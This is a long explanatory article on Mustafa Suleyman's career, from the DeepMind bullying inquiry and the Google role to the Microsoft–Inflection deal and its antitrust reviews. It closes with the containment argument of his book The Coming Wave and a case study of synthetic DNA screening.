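# Mustafa Suleyman's path from DeepMind to Google, Inflection AI and Microsoft AI

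## DeepMind, the 2019 leave and the Google post: what happened and what is disputed

Mustafa Suleyman is a British AI entrepreneur who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and the startup Inflection AI in 2022. He has led Microsoft's AI division, Microsoft AI, since March 2024. In his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), he argued that societies must contain AI. He now leads Microsoft's effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans across most intellectual work. He went on leave from DeepMind in 2019, after staff complained about his management, and then spent two years in a policy post at Google before co-founding Inflection. The people and companies involved have given conflicting explanations of this episode.

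Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Hassabis, who became chief executive, and Legg, who became chief scientist, were researchers at University College London. Suleyman was a childhood friend of Hassabis. He had dropped out of a degree in philosophy and theology at Oxford, set up a counselling service for young Muslims, worked for the mayor of London and then started a consultancy with clients such as the UN and Shell, according to Shead (2019), in *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding*. The three wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. In Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, a January 2022 podcast interview with the venture capital firm that was then taking him on, Suleyman recalls that in 2010 it was close to taboo for a researcher to claim to work on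 AI. He also says that Legg's doctoral work won him over because it gathered 65 definitions of intelligence and merged them into one formulation that engineers could measure progress against.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, according to *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019). Greylock puts the price at $650 million, roughly the same sum at the exchange rate of the time. Company filings that Shead examined show that, at the sale, Hassabis held about 21% of the shares, Suleyman a little over 5% and Legg 4.5%. DeepMind became famous for programs that learned to play games, above all AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

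Suleyman ran the Applied division, which turned research into products for health, energy and Google, and he led the company's ethics work. His teams trained systems to find breast cancer in mammograms and to recognise about 50 eye diseases in retinal scans. They also cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres, by 30% according to the figure he gave Greylock. Talks with National Grid, the British electricity network operator, did not lead to a deal.

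The largest of these ventures was DeepMind Health, which Suleyman built into a unit of about 100 people. It was also the one whose problems became public. Its first product, an app called Streams, alerted doctors to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. To test it, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In July 2017 the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, chiefly because it had not adequately told patients about this use of their data. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) shows that the finding was against the trust, not DeepMind, a distinction later press accounts often missed. The regulator asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit. Suleyman apologised at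 the time.

A peer-reviewed evaluation found that the Streams app cut the average cost of admitting a patient with acute kidney injury by 17%, according to Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave ‘until end of the year’* (2019). But in November 2018 Google moved the Streams team into a new division, Google Health, and took the daily running of the unit away from Suleyman.

### The governance talks

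Over the same years, the founders negotiated with Google about who would control their most advanced AI. In these governance talks, which ran from 2015 to 2019, they sought independent oversight of DeepMind's work. The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026), by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). According to CFR, Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, so Hassabis's view of events is probably well represented in the book.

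The idea went back to the sale. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who later started Inflection with Suleyman, said in the Greylock interview that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board part of the deal. Suleyman replied that Google's people had found the request even stranger than the plan to build AGI. The first attempt, a safety board, failed in August 2015.

The founders then made a stronger proposal, for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet and three independents. On a simple majority vote, either company would have needed at least two of the independents to outvote the other, so Alphabet would have given up the final say over a laboratory it owned and funded.

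The plan's weak point was money, even though Hoffman pledged $1 billion to support it. DeepMind lost $649 million in 2019 alone, and at that rate the pledge would have covered about a year and a half of losses. Google also forgave DeepMind more than $1 billion in loans over the same period. DeepMind's leaders announced the plan to staff in June 2017, but it never took effect, and the talks collapsed without giving DeepMind the independent board. Suleyman conceded in 2022 that the founders had made many mistakes in how they went about it.

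Smaller experiments in oversight also failed. An independent panel meant to scrutinise DeepMind and report publicly each year disbanded in late 2018, after its members objected that they could not see enough of the company's research and strategy. Google's outside ethics council lasted about a week in 2019.

DeepMind has since moved closer to Google. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman in August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab day to day, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

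Suleyman's part in the talks is relevant to his leave. A LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book got the impression that he was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board (*Book review*). He was also among those who resisted Google's AI work for the US Department of Defense (Silicon UK, *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm*). So by 2019 Google had reasons to find him awkward that had nothing to do with how he treated his staff.

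### The leave and the move to Google

Suleyman dates the complaints to 2017 and 2018 and attributes them to "a couple of colleagues". In August 2021, Insider (as Business Insider was then called) published an investigation that described a longer and harsher history. According to Tech Brew's summary, *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021), employees had complained for years of bullying and public humiliation. One former employee remembered Suleyman saying, "I crush people." At least two incidents had reportedly ended in confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each.

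DeepMind hired an outside lawyer to investigate, and the inquiry took three months. The lawyer found that Suleyman had bullied staff, according to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (*Google AI Unit’s High Ideals Are Tainted With Secrecy*). The leave began in July 2019, according to Tech Brew.

Suleyman's leave became public only on August 21, when Bloomberg reported that DeepMind had placed him on leave after controversy over some of his projects. A spokeswoman said that he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years" and gave no reason. She told Business Insider that the decision was mutual and that the company expected him back by the end of the year. Suleyman tweeted the next day that he was taking a break to recharge.

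On December 5, 2019, Suleyman announced that he would join Google in January rather than return to his old job. Hassabis confirmed the departure the same day in DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019). He thanked Suleyman warmly for a decade's work and did not mention complaints or an inquiry.

The Wall Street Journal made the link between the inquiry and the move public thirteen months later. Net World's *AI Will define Google's Future. For Now, it be a management* (2021) is a reworded copy of the Journal's story. According to the Journal, DeepMind had stripped Suleyman of most of his management duties in late 2019 after staff accused him of bullying. DeepMind and Google confirmed the investigation in a joint statement but refused to disclose its findings. They added that, as a result of the investigation, Suleyman was undergoing professional training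 and was not managing large teams.

At Google he became vice president for AI policy, a post two levels below Pichai. He said he would work with Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, and Jeff Dean, its head of AI, on the opportunities and effects of applied AI. Bloomberg's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Exits Google for VC Firm Greylock* reports that his title also covered product management by the time he left. Hoffman said Suleyman had worked on large-scale models as well as on safety, regulation and governance.

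Tech Brew also reports that Suleyman had a seat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, an internal body that vetted sensitive projects. That seat may predate the new job, because Turner and Bergen had already reported in August 2019 that he served on a similar small internal group, which Google had formed after an uproar over a Pentagon contract. The two companies praised his contributions on policy and regulation, but none of these accounts credits him with a particular policy, regulatory submission or decision.

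### How the parties explain it

The complainants' case rests largely on the order of events. Employees reported mistreatment, a lawyer upheld the charge of bullying, and within months Suleyman was a vice president at the parent company. Some DeepMind staff were unhappy about the appointment and about Dean's tweet welcoming him. Matt Whaley, an official of the trade union Unite, told Olson that the DeepMind employees he had advised were unusually afraid to raise concerns, and that the company's apparent protection of executives had discouraged them from doing so.

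Tech Brew contrasts Suleyman's treatment with Google's quick removal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team. The comparison is loose, since those cases centered on disputed research and, in Mitchell's case, an allegation of sharing internal documents. The settlements are better evidence. They don't prove misconduct, because employers sometimes pay to end a claim they think is weak, but two payments of that size suggest that DeepMind saw more at stake than a brusque manner.

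DeepMind and Google can answer that they acted as a careful employer should. They brought in an outsider, took Suleyman out of line management, required training and found him work that did not involve running large teams. DeepMind's leaders also told staff, in an email that leaked in August 2021, that his management style had fallen short of the standards they expected. Confidentiality can protect people who complain as well as the person they accuse, and removal from management is a defensible penalty for bad management. Whether it was sufficient depends on how serious the conduct was, which the companies have declined to disclose. Their position is weaker still on candour, because for seventeen months the official public explanation for his leave was a rest after a hectic decade.

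In January 2021 Suleyman told the Journal that he accepted feedback that he had driven people too hard and at times managed unconstructively, and he apologised without reservation. A year later he went further with Hoffman, saying "I really screwed up." He said he had been relentless, had unreasonable expectations of what people should deliver and when, and was sorry for the hurt he had caused. He had been working for several years with a coach, who had interviewed people who used to report to him at DeepMind.

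Suleyman's apology was fuller than executives usually give, but it was for excessive pressure, while the complaints in Insider's investigation were of bullying and humiliation in front of others. Hoffman, a friend of more than ten years and a partner at the firm Suleyman was joining, did not press him on the difference.

Some colleagues thought the conduct was normal for a founder. That defence has some merit where pace and pressure are concerned. Applied had to deliver working products to hospitals and Google's own teams, while much of the rest of DeepMind could work to the slower timetable of research, so the same behaviour may have looked worse there than in an ordinary startup. But by 2017 DeepMind had a large staff and had belonged to Google for three years. And what founders usually do cannot settle whether Suleyman humiliated people, or whether DeepMind should have tolerated it.

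Mallaby thinks the complaints were real but also convenient for Hassabis, the chief executive, for whom Suleyman had become a difficult partner. Hassabis's farewell post fits this reading to some degree. Just before announcing Suleyman's exit, he wrote that he had been formalising a leadership team with "seasoned experience" for DeepMind's second decade, and he named Kavukcuoglu and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as the people leading much of the work. Mallaby's view is also somewhat more credible because it is unflattering to Hassabis, the book's main subject, who gave Mallaby so much time.

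It cannot show that Hassabis prompted the complaints or influenced the lawyer, and the complaints could be true even if he benefited from them. Mallaby also describes bitter memories between the two men, whereas Suleyman said in December 2025 that they were still good friends and in regular touch, according to Fortune (2025). His remark is weak evidence about 2019 either way, because friendships can recover and chief executives of rival AI groups have reasons to be polite in interviews.

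The first press reports instead linked the leave to Suleyman's projects and to Google. Sifted's *Alarm bells ring after Mustafa Suleyman placed on leave from AI lab* (2019) asked whether the leave signalled a rift between DeepMind and its owner. This was a reasonable guess in August 2019. Suleyman had been through the Royal Free affair and had lost his health unit nine months earlier. As Shead pointed out, the period in which the founders could earn further payments from the sale had also ended in March, so he could leave without losing money. Bloomberg was still linking the leave to disputed projects in January 2022, a year after DeepMind and Google had confirmed the inquiry.

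### What the inquiry found, and whether he chose to go

DeepMind has not published the lawyer's report. The only public account of its finding comes from Olson, who says it was bullying but gives no source. DeepMind and Suleyman both declined to comment on her statement. The leaked email and Suleyman's two apologies all concede a serious failure of management but do not use the word "bullying". No one has claimed on the record that the lawyer cleared him. The inquiry most likely upheld at least part of the complaints, in terms stronger than "demanding". It is not known how many people or which incidents it covered.

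This is strong evidence against the projects theory as a full explanation, because DeepMind and Google themselves tied the training and the limits on his role to the investigation. It is much weaker evidence against the view of Mallaby, who accepts the complaints as genuine and asks who gained from them.

The word "mutual" probably overstates how freely Suleyman agreed to the leave. He has described a choice that he faced, and the account of the review meeting is contested, so he may well have formally agreed to the terms. But if he did, he was under pressure from an inquiry into his conduct, and he lost most of his management duties by the end of the year. He also did not return "by the end of the year" as promised, although DeepMind may have meant the promise when it made it in August. No public evidence shows when the company decided that he would not come back.

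The lawyer's report, with the complainants' names removed, and the dated letters between Suleyman and DeepMind from the summer of 2019 would settle most of this. The report would show what he did and how often, and the letters would show who proposed the leave and what would have happened if he had refused. If those stay private, DeepMind could release the people who settled from their confidentiality terms, as Olson urged the company to do for harassment settlements in general.

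## Inflection AI and the move to Microsoft: a hiring or a takeover

Suleyman has since blamed Google's caution about chatbots for his departure in January 2022. "We got frustrated at Google because we couldn't launch LaMDA," he said on a podcast after moving to Microsoft, Windows Central reported. He called LaMDA, a Google language model built for conversation, "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT". According to ITC.ua, he recalled that half of those involved were ready to launch, while the other half worried about safety and harm to Google's search business. He said he then "basically left" to raise money and build a computing cluster, according to ITPro.

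He gave this account after ChatGPT had shown how valuable such a product could be. His position at Google had other drawbacks, since he had not been managing large teams after the bullying inquiry. At the time, he told TechCrunch that he was eager to work with early-stage founders, whom he found "super fearless". But he was already thinking about language models, and said in the Greylock interview that OpenAI's success in scaling them up had taken his breath away. So he did not invent his interest in chatbots afterwards, though the claim that Google's refusal drove him out rests mainly on his word.

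He was briefly a venture partner at Greylock, advising young companies and looking for others to fund. On March 8, 2022, he announced Inflection AI, with himself as chief executive, Karén Simonyan as chief scientist and Hoffman on the board. The fullest public record of the company is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK.

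Simonyan had been a researcher at DeepMind. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, credited him with leading work on major advances including AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero had thirteen authors, so others share that credit. Simonyan joined Microsoft with Suleyman as chief scientist of Microsoft AI, and in November 2025 he became chief scientist of its new superintelligence team, according to Fortune (2025).

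### The company and its chatbot

Inflection raised $225 million in its first round in May 2022 and $1.3 billion in June 2023, the second time at a valuation of $4 billion. The backers of the second round included Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. Much of the plan depended on computing power. Suleyman told the podcast that Inflection had built a cluster of 22,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. The company worked on the cluster with Nvidia and the cloud provider CoreWeave.

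The founders set Inflection up as a public benefit corporation, a US legal form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Because the form gives outsiders no vote, it was a much weaker check than the board with independent members that DeepMind's founders had wanted from Google.

In July 2023 Inflection joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary safety commitments at the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. The commitments included testing systems before release with help from outside experts, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and developing ways to mark AI-generated content.

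Pi, short for "personal intelligence", came out in May 2023 as a free chatbot. Inflection wanted it to be a companion that could act as a coach, confidant and sounding board as well as a source of information. When a reporter for Fortune (2023) mentioned some pressing deadlines, Pi sympathised, asked about them and offered to help plan the work. Inflection had trained it to give short replies, partly to make it less likely to stray from its guardrails. The company described Pi's manner as emotional intelligence and considered itself the leader in it. The CMA found no objective way to measure this, and several rivals said they were not focusing on it.

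The last model Inflection released before the deal, Inflection-2.5, was roughly level with many competitors on common tests, according to Microsoft's evidence to the CMA. It also cost less to train and run than some of the leading models. But Pi did not catch on widely. Inflection reported a million daily and six million monthly users in March 2024. In February, Pi ranked tenth by UK web visits among the fourteen chatbots the CMA compared, with less than 5% of the total, while ChatGPT had 60–70%. These figures exclude app use, so they may understate Pi's following, but its share was also flat while many rivals grew.

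Suleyman has conceded that Pi was late, telling the podcast that "all bets were off" by the time it appeared because OpenAI had taken off. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's future models, given how few people used Pi. The company had one of the world's larger AI clusters, but its product was free and it had no obvious way to fund the next round of training.

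### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft and Inflection signed a letter of intent on March 1, 2024 and announced the deal on March 19. Nadella's memo to staff said that "several members" of the Inflection team had chosen to come along. In fact almost the whole team moved, about 70 people by the estimate in Redmond Channel Partner (2024). The license-and-hire deal, meaning one in which a large company hires most of a startup's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company, had five main parts:

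- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees.
- For a fee, Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive license to its intellectual property as it stood on that date.
- For a second payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the recruitment.
- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how the startup could spend it.
- Some of the people who had moved would give Inflection technical help during a transition.

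Microsoft also took over computing clusters. It was no stranger to the company, having already invested in it and lent it money.

Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC*, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the payment at about $650 million. Press reports at the time divided this into roughly $620 million for the license and $30 million for the legal waiver. The CMA blacked out both sums in its published decision, so the split has not been officially confirmed.

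Inflection used the money to pay back its investors. Those in the first round reportedly received 1.5 times what they had put in, and later investors 1.1 times. If this applied to all the money raised, the payments would total almost $1.8 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid. Either Inflection also had a lot of unspent cash to return, or part of the $1.3 billion had come in a form other than cash, such as computing credit.

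The figures make more sense as the price of a team than of a license, because Inflection could still sell the same technology to others, and AI models go out of date quickly without people to develop them. The $650 million comes to about $9.3 million for each of the 70 employees, not counting their Microsoft salaries. The waiver alone comes to more than $400,000 each. Inflection also repaid its investors, as startups normally do when they are sold.

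On the other hand, $650 million was only about a sixth of Inflection's valuation nine months earlier, and Microsoft did not get the company's shares, its brand or Pi's users. Inflection kept Pi and ownership of its technology, appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI to businesses. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was leaving the consumer chatbot business, but Pi stayed online. In August 2024 Inflection announced a cap on free use of Pi and a way to export conversations.

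### Whether a team is a business

Microsoft's best argument is that people are free to change jobs. Each employee who joined Microsoft resigned individually and accepted a separate offer. No offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the license only so that the new employees could use what they knew without being sued. It also said it had no use for a second chatbot because it had already built its own, Copilot. Neowin's *The FTC has reportedly started an antitrust probe of Microsoft's deal* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the agreements let Inflection go on "pursuing its independent business". Inflection presented the deal as a chance to concentrate on business customers.

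The CMA disagreed. Under UK law, a merger brings together two "enterprises", and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. A 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling distinguishes acquiring an enterprise from buying "bare assets". The test is whether the buyer got more than it could have by hiring people and buying equipment separately, and whether the extra value came from those assets having already worked together.

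The CMA concluded that Microsoft did get more. The team arrived with established projects, shared know-how and experience of working together, so it could start on Microsoft's products immediately. It also continued at least the consumer side of Inflection's work. The license strengthened the CMA's conclusion, but the CMA said that the team and its know-how would have been enough alone. According to the law firm Weil, the authority had not previously considered a hiring deal of this kind in practice.

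The CMA's argument is stronger. Inflection and Microsoft had to sign the legal waiver before Microsoft could make the job offers, so it is hard to see the move as dozens of people each deciding to change employer. Microsoft made the offers separately, as it points out, and so did take a risk on how many people would come. But the core of one company still moved to another, with the right to keep using its technology.

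The weakness in the CMA's position is the unclear line between hiring and a takeover. Five engineers who leave a company together also know how to work with one another, but few people would call their departure a merger. The CMA decides case by case, which lets it consider more than a deal's legal form but makes it hard for employers to know in advance when a group hire will count as a merger.

Microsoft's unredacted board papers would help a great deal in settling whether the deal was a hiring or a takeover. They should show what value the company put on the team and on the license, and whether it would have paid the same if half the staff had refused to come. Inflection's later contracts would provide a check on the license fee. If other customers paid close to $620 million for similar rights, Microsoft's description of the deal would be much more credible. The team's first work plans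 at Microsoft would show how much it continued Inflection's projects and how much it joined Copilot's.

### Why no regulator stopped it

Having found that the deal was a merger, the CMA could review it only if the companies also had a combined share of at least 25% of some service in the UK. Copilot and Pi each had less than 5% of chatbot visits, too little to meet the test on their own. The CMA reached 60–70% by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the ground that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI.

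On September 4, 2024 the CMA cleared the deal, concluding that Inflection was not a strong competitor and was unlikely to become one. Few of Microsoft's internal documents mentioned Inflection, most rival developers did not know its products well, and potential business customers thought the products offered nothing they could not get elsewhere. The CMA also accepted that Inflection had a talented team. Good engineers can be worth a lot to a company with money and customers even if their own product was failing, which may explain the sum Microsoft paid despite Inflection's weakness as a competitor.

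The European Commission also regarded the agreements as a merger, according to IEU Monitoring (2024), but the deal fell below the EU's thresholds for review. Seven member states asked the Commission to examine it anyway. Legal Era reported that they withdrew their requests after the EU's top court limited the Commission's power to take such cases, and that the Commission then dropped the matter.

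Germany's competition regulator, the Bundeskartellamt, called the deal a "de facto takeover" in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), because Microsoft had obtained both the workforce and the use of Inflection's key intellectual property. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2024), the regulator thought that the staff and the agreements made up Inflection's entire competitive potential. The price was above the €400 million threshold at which Germany can review the purchase of a company with low sales. But the company must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few users there, so the regulator closed the case in November 2024.

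Critics say companies use these deals to avoid merger review. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes them as often an advanced form of "killer acquisition", in which a large company buys a young rival to remove it, and as frequently aimed at avoiding the duty to notify a merger. The European evidence offers little support for this charge in Inflection's case. The CMA reviewed the deal despite its form. In Germany, Pi had too few users for a review even if Microsoft had bought every share. A full purchase would also have fallen short of the EU thresholds, which depend on turnover.

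The German regulator's president, Andreas Mundt, has proposed lowering the price threshold to €300 million and counting a company's likely future operations in the country, according to the law firm Noerr. Only the second change could have made the Inflection deal subject to merger review, since the deal had already passed the existing threshold. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft/Inflection* (2025) suggests instead using the ban on abuse of a dominant position against deals that fall outside merger review.

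The critics have a stronger case in the United States. In 2024 companies generally had to consider reporting an acquisition to the authorities once it was worth $119.5 million, and Microsoft's reported payment was more than five times that. US practice generally counts an exclusive license as the purchase of an asset, but doesn't count a non-exclusive license or the hiring of staff. The form of the deal could therefore have determined whether the companies reported it.

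In June 2024 news emerged that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review. Microsoft said it was confident that it had met its reporting obligations, according to GeekWire. It could have met them even if critics are right about why it structured the deal this way. By November 2024 the FTC had opened a much wider investigation of Microsoft, which Fortune (2024) expected the agency's next chair to inherit. TechYes' *Microsoft ftc antitrust investigation cloud ai* describes later demands for information about the company's cloud and software businesses. The FTC has announced no finding on the Inflection deal.

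## The Coming Wave: the case for containing AI and the objections to it

In September 2023, six months before the Microsoft deal and while still running Inflection, Suleyman published *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar, a British writer and publisher. The book argues that AI might be impossible to control. They define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". They also use the word for the technical, social and legal mechanisms that would work together to make this possible, at every level from computer code to treaties. Later they use a lower standard, calling a technology contained when people know how it can fail and can manage the failures. Air travel meets the lower standard, though no government could realistically shut it down. Much of the dispute over the book depends on which standard readers apply.

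### Why the authors think containment looks impossible

*The Coming Wave* argues from history that almost every important technology, from the plough to the phone, has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. It calls these periods of spread "waves". Each wave grows from a general-purpose technology, one with uses across a whole society, such as writing or electricity. Inventors soon lose control of what they have made. In a passage that Rowe (2025) excerpts in *FROM THE PAGE*, Thomas Edison intends the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, and is horrified that most people want to play music on it. Likewise, the makers of refrigerators did not intend to damage the ozone layer.

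In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs objected that professional historians would find the wave metaphor simplistic. The refrigerator example partly supports them, because in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. But industry could find substitutes, and a country that gave up the chemicals did not fall behind its rivals.

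Suleyman and Bhaskar treat nuclear weapons as a partial exception. Only nine states have them, some eighty years after the first bomb. They attribute this to the cost and difficulty of building a bomb, the fear of retaliation and a deliberate effort to stop the spread, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They also point to a long record of accidents and near misses, so the world has partly been lucky. Bill Gates, in *My favorite book on AI* (2024), agreed that the precedent doesn't carry over well. He wrote that physical security and strict access controls could contain nuclear weapons, whereas people can develop AI and biotechnology cheaply and in private. This is truer of using an AI model than of training a leading one, which takes large numbers of advanced chips.

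The new wave consists mainly of AI and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of living things). *The Coming Wave* says four features make it harder to hold back than earlier waves.

- Asymmetry means that a small group can do harm out of all proportion to its size. SuperSummary, a study guide, recounts the book's example from Ukraine in 2022, when hobbyists, software engineers and soldiers used small drones carrying explosives to help force a Russian column to retreat.
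- Hyper-evolution is very fast improvement, which leaves regulators and defenders little time to catch up.
- Omni-use means that one technology serves a huge range of purposes. AI that searches for new drugs can also search for poisons.
- Autonomy is the growing ability of systems to act without a person directing each step, even though their makers cannot explain in detail how they work.

*The Coming Wave* concedes that the third feature is old in a simple form, since a knife can chop onions or kill, but argues that people can apply AI more broadly and quickly. Autonomy is the truly new feature, and it most weakens the comparison with earlier technologies.

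Several incentives push the wave forward. Governments fear falling behind other governments, companies and investors expect enormous profits, and researchers win status by publishing openly. Inventors also have egos and want to be first. A country or company that stopped alone would lose these rewards without stopping anyone else. Gates accepted this too, and said he might press a button to slow AI for 30 or 40 years if one existed. In his Washington Post review of the book, *We can't stop AI, but here's how we might shape its effects*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was more sceptical about the pace and complained that Suleyman took exponential progress for granted.

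### The dilemma

The authors expect that if the technologies spread freely, someone will eventually cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. Suleyman recalls a university seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic where a professor described the falling price of DNA synthesizers, machines that make DNA to order. The professor concluded that one person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Others in the room looked for reasons to doubt it, and Suleyman stayed silent. He calls this reaction pessimism aversion, the habit of looking away from frightening possibilities.

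The anecdote explains Suleyman's alarm better than it supports the professor's estimate. People may reject a grim forecast because it frightens them or because it is wrong, and a theory that attributes their doubts to fear gives no way to determine which reason applies.

Governments that take the danger seriously might try to stop every dangerous laboratory or AI system. To be sure of succeeding, they would have to watch almost everyone, and the authors regard the resulting surveillance state as a disaster of its own. The remaining option is to stop development, but they think this is unlikely and would also be harmful, because societies need new technology to cope with climate change and ageing populations. They add that stagnant societies tend to collapse. This last part of the argument is the weakest, because even if a society that gave up all new technology would decline, it doesn't follow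 that one would decline after delaying a few kinds of AI.

The first chapter ends by saying that containment does not look possible and that it "must be possible". These statements are compatible because the first is a forecast based on today's incentives and institutions, while the second expresses how badly the authors think people need a different outcome. In later chapters, Suleyman says his proposals might change those conditions enough to give containment a chance, but admits they may fail. However, needing a solution is not evidence that one exists. Mitcham and Fuchs asked whether Suleyman was showing the same pessimism aversion he warned against.

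### The ten steps

The proposals work outward from the people who build the technology to the public as a whole:

1. Technical safety: governments and companies should fund an "Apollo program" of research, with a guaranteed share of corporate research budgets, and engineers should build a reliable off switch.
2. Audits: developers should let outsiders inspect and attack their systems to check that the safeguards work.
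3. Choke points: governments should use the few places where supply is concentrated, such as advanced chips and cloud computing, to slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: developers should take responsibility for safety from the start, and critics should join them in building the technology.
5. Businesses: founders and investors should create companies that pursue a social purpose as well as profit, which Suleyman had tried to do in the governance talks with Google.
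6. Government: states should build technology themselves, license the most powerful systems, record the harms they cause and shift taxes towards capital and automation.
7. Alliances: countries should agree on common limits, as they did with nuclear treaties, and set up an international body to audit AI.
8. Culture: researchers and companies should share their failures openly, as airlines do after accidents.
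9. Movements: citizens should put pressure on everyone else in the list.
10. Coherence: all of them should make sure that the measures reinforce one another.

Reviewers found much of this too general to act on, beginning with the first step. Mitcham and Fuchs called many of the proposals naive. They argued that Apollo engineers had a clear goal and could tell when they had reached it, while AI safety is a "wicked problem", meaning that people dispute its goals and no one can clearly recognise a solution. In a 2023 review, also titled *The Coming Wave* and posted on LessWrong and his own blog, the investor Peter McCluskey argued that a big central project suits areas where researchers agree on what they want, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He warned that it could crowd out better ideas in areas where nobody is sure of the right question, such as how to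 give an AI its goals. Captain Brad Worley, reviewing the book for the US Air University journal *Æther*, accepted the steps as a starting point but doubted that anyone could predict the wave so confidently.

Suleyman's reply is in the book, where he describes the ten steps as groundwork meant to buy time. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that he has no finished plan, and Gates thought it unfair to expect one. It is a weaker answer to McCluskey, who wanted to know which rules governments could actually enforce. The steps are not ranked by priority, so they give a minister with a limited budget little guidance.

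### A trial of the steps: screening synthetic DNA

The danger that the professor described at the seminar has since become a test of the approach. Anyone who builds a virus from scratch needs synthetic DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialist companies. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide by the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), counts about 200 companies worldwide that sell gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. The seller learns from each order who the customer is and what they want. IFP and its research partners compared more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising.

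This is a choke point of the kind described in the third step, and it works only with the other steps. Engineers have to write software that recognises dangerous sequences. WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026) describes a 2025 *Science* paper showing that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that the screening software did not reliably catch. Researchers then wrote patches that improved detection. Auditors also have to test the sellers, and several such tests have shown that a determined buyer can still get hazardous sequences.

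The main reason is commercial. A group of DNA makers began screening voluntarily in 2009, but a company that screens pays the cost while everyone shares the benefit, so its competitors can undercut it. According to IFP, AI has cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, which helps but still leaves a seller with little private reason to pay, so government is needed. In June 2026 Suleyman, Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) also lists executives of DNA companies among the signatories.

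On November 5, 2026 the US government went part of the way. Scientists with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both orders and customers. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by Science, says that the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so until October 2027. It also gathers the experts' complaints:

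- The policy does not bind researchers without federal money, or anyone outside the United States.
- It exempts the shortest sequences, which Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks leaves room for evasion.
- It covers new synthesizers but not the many already in laboratories.
- The standards agency NIST must run it without any assurance of enough money.

Only Congress can extend the DNA screening requirement beyond federal grantees, as NTI points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

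Screening can still work despite leaks like these, because it can block an order, deter a buyer who fears being caught, or leave records that help investigators find the buyer afterwards. IFP compares it with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of vehicles had one, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. In the guide's model, raising the share of sellers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but protection improves quickly above 50–60%. The guide's target is more than 80%. These precise thresholds deserve some caution because they depend on advocates' assumptions about how attackers behave.

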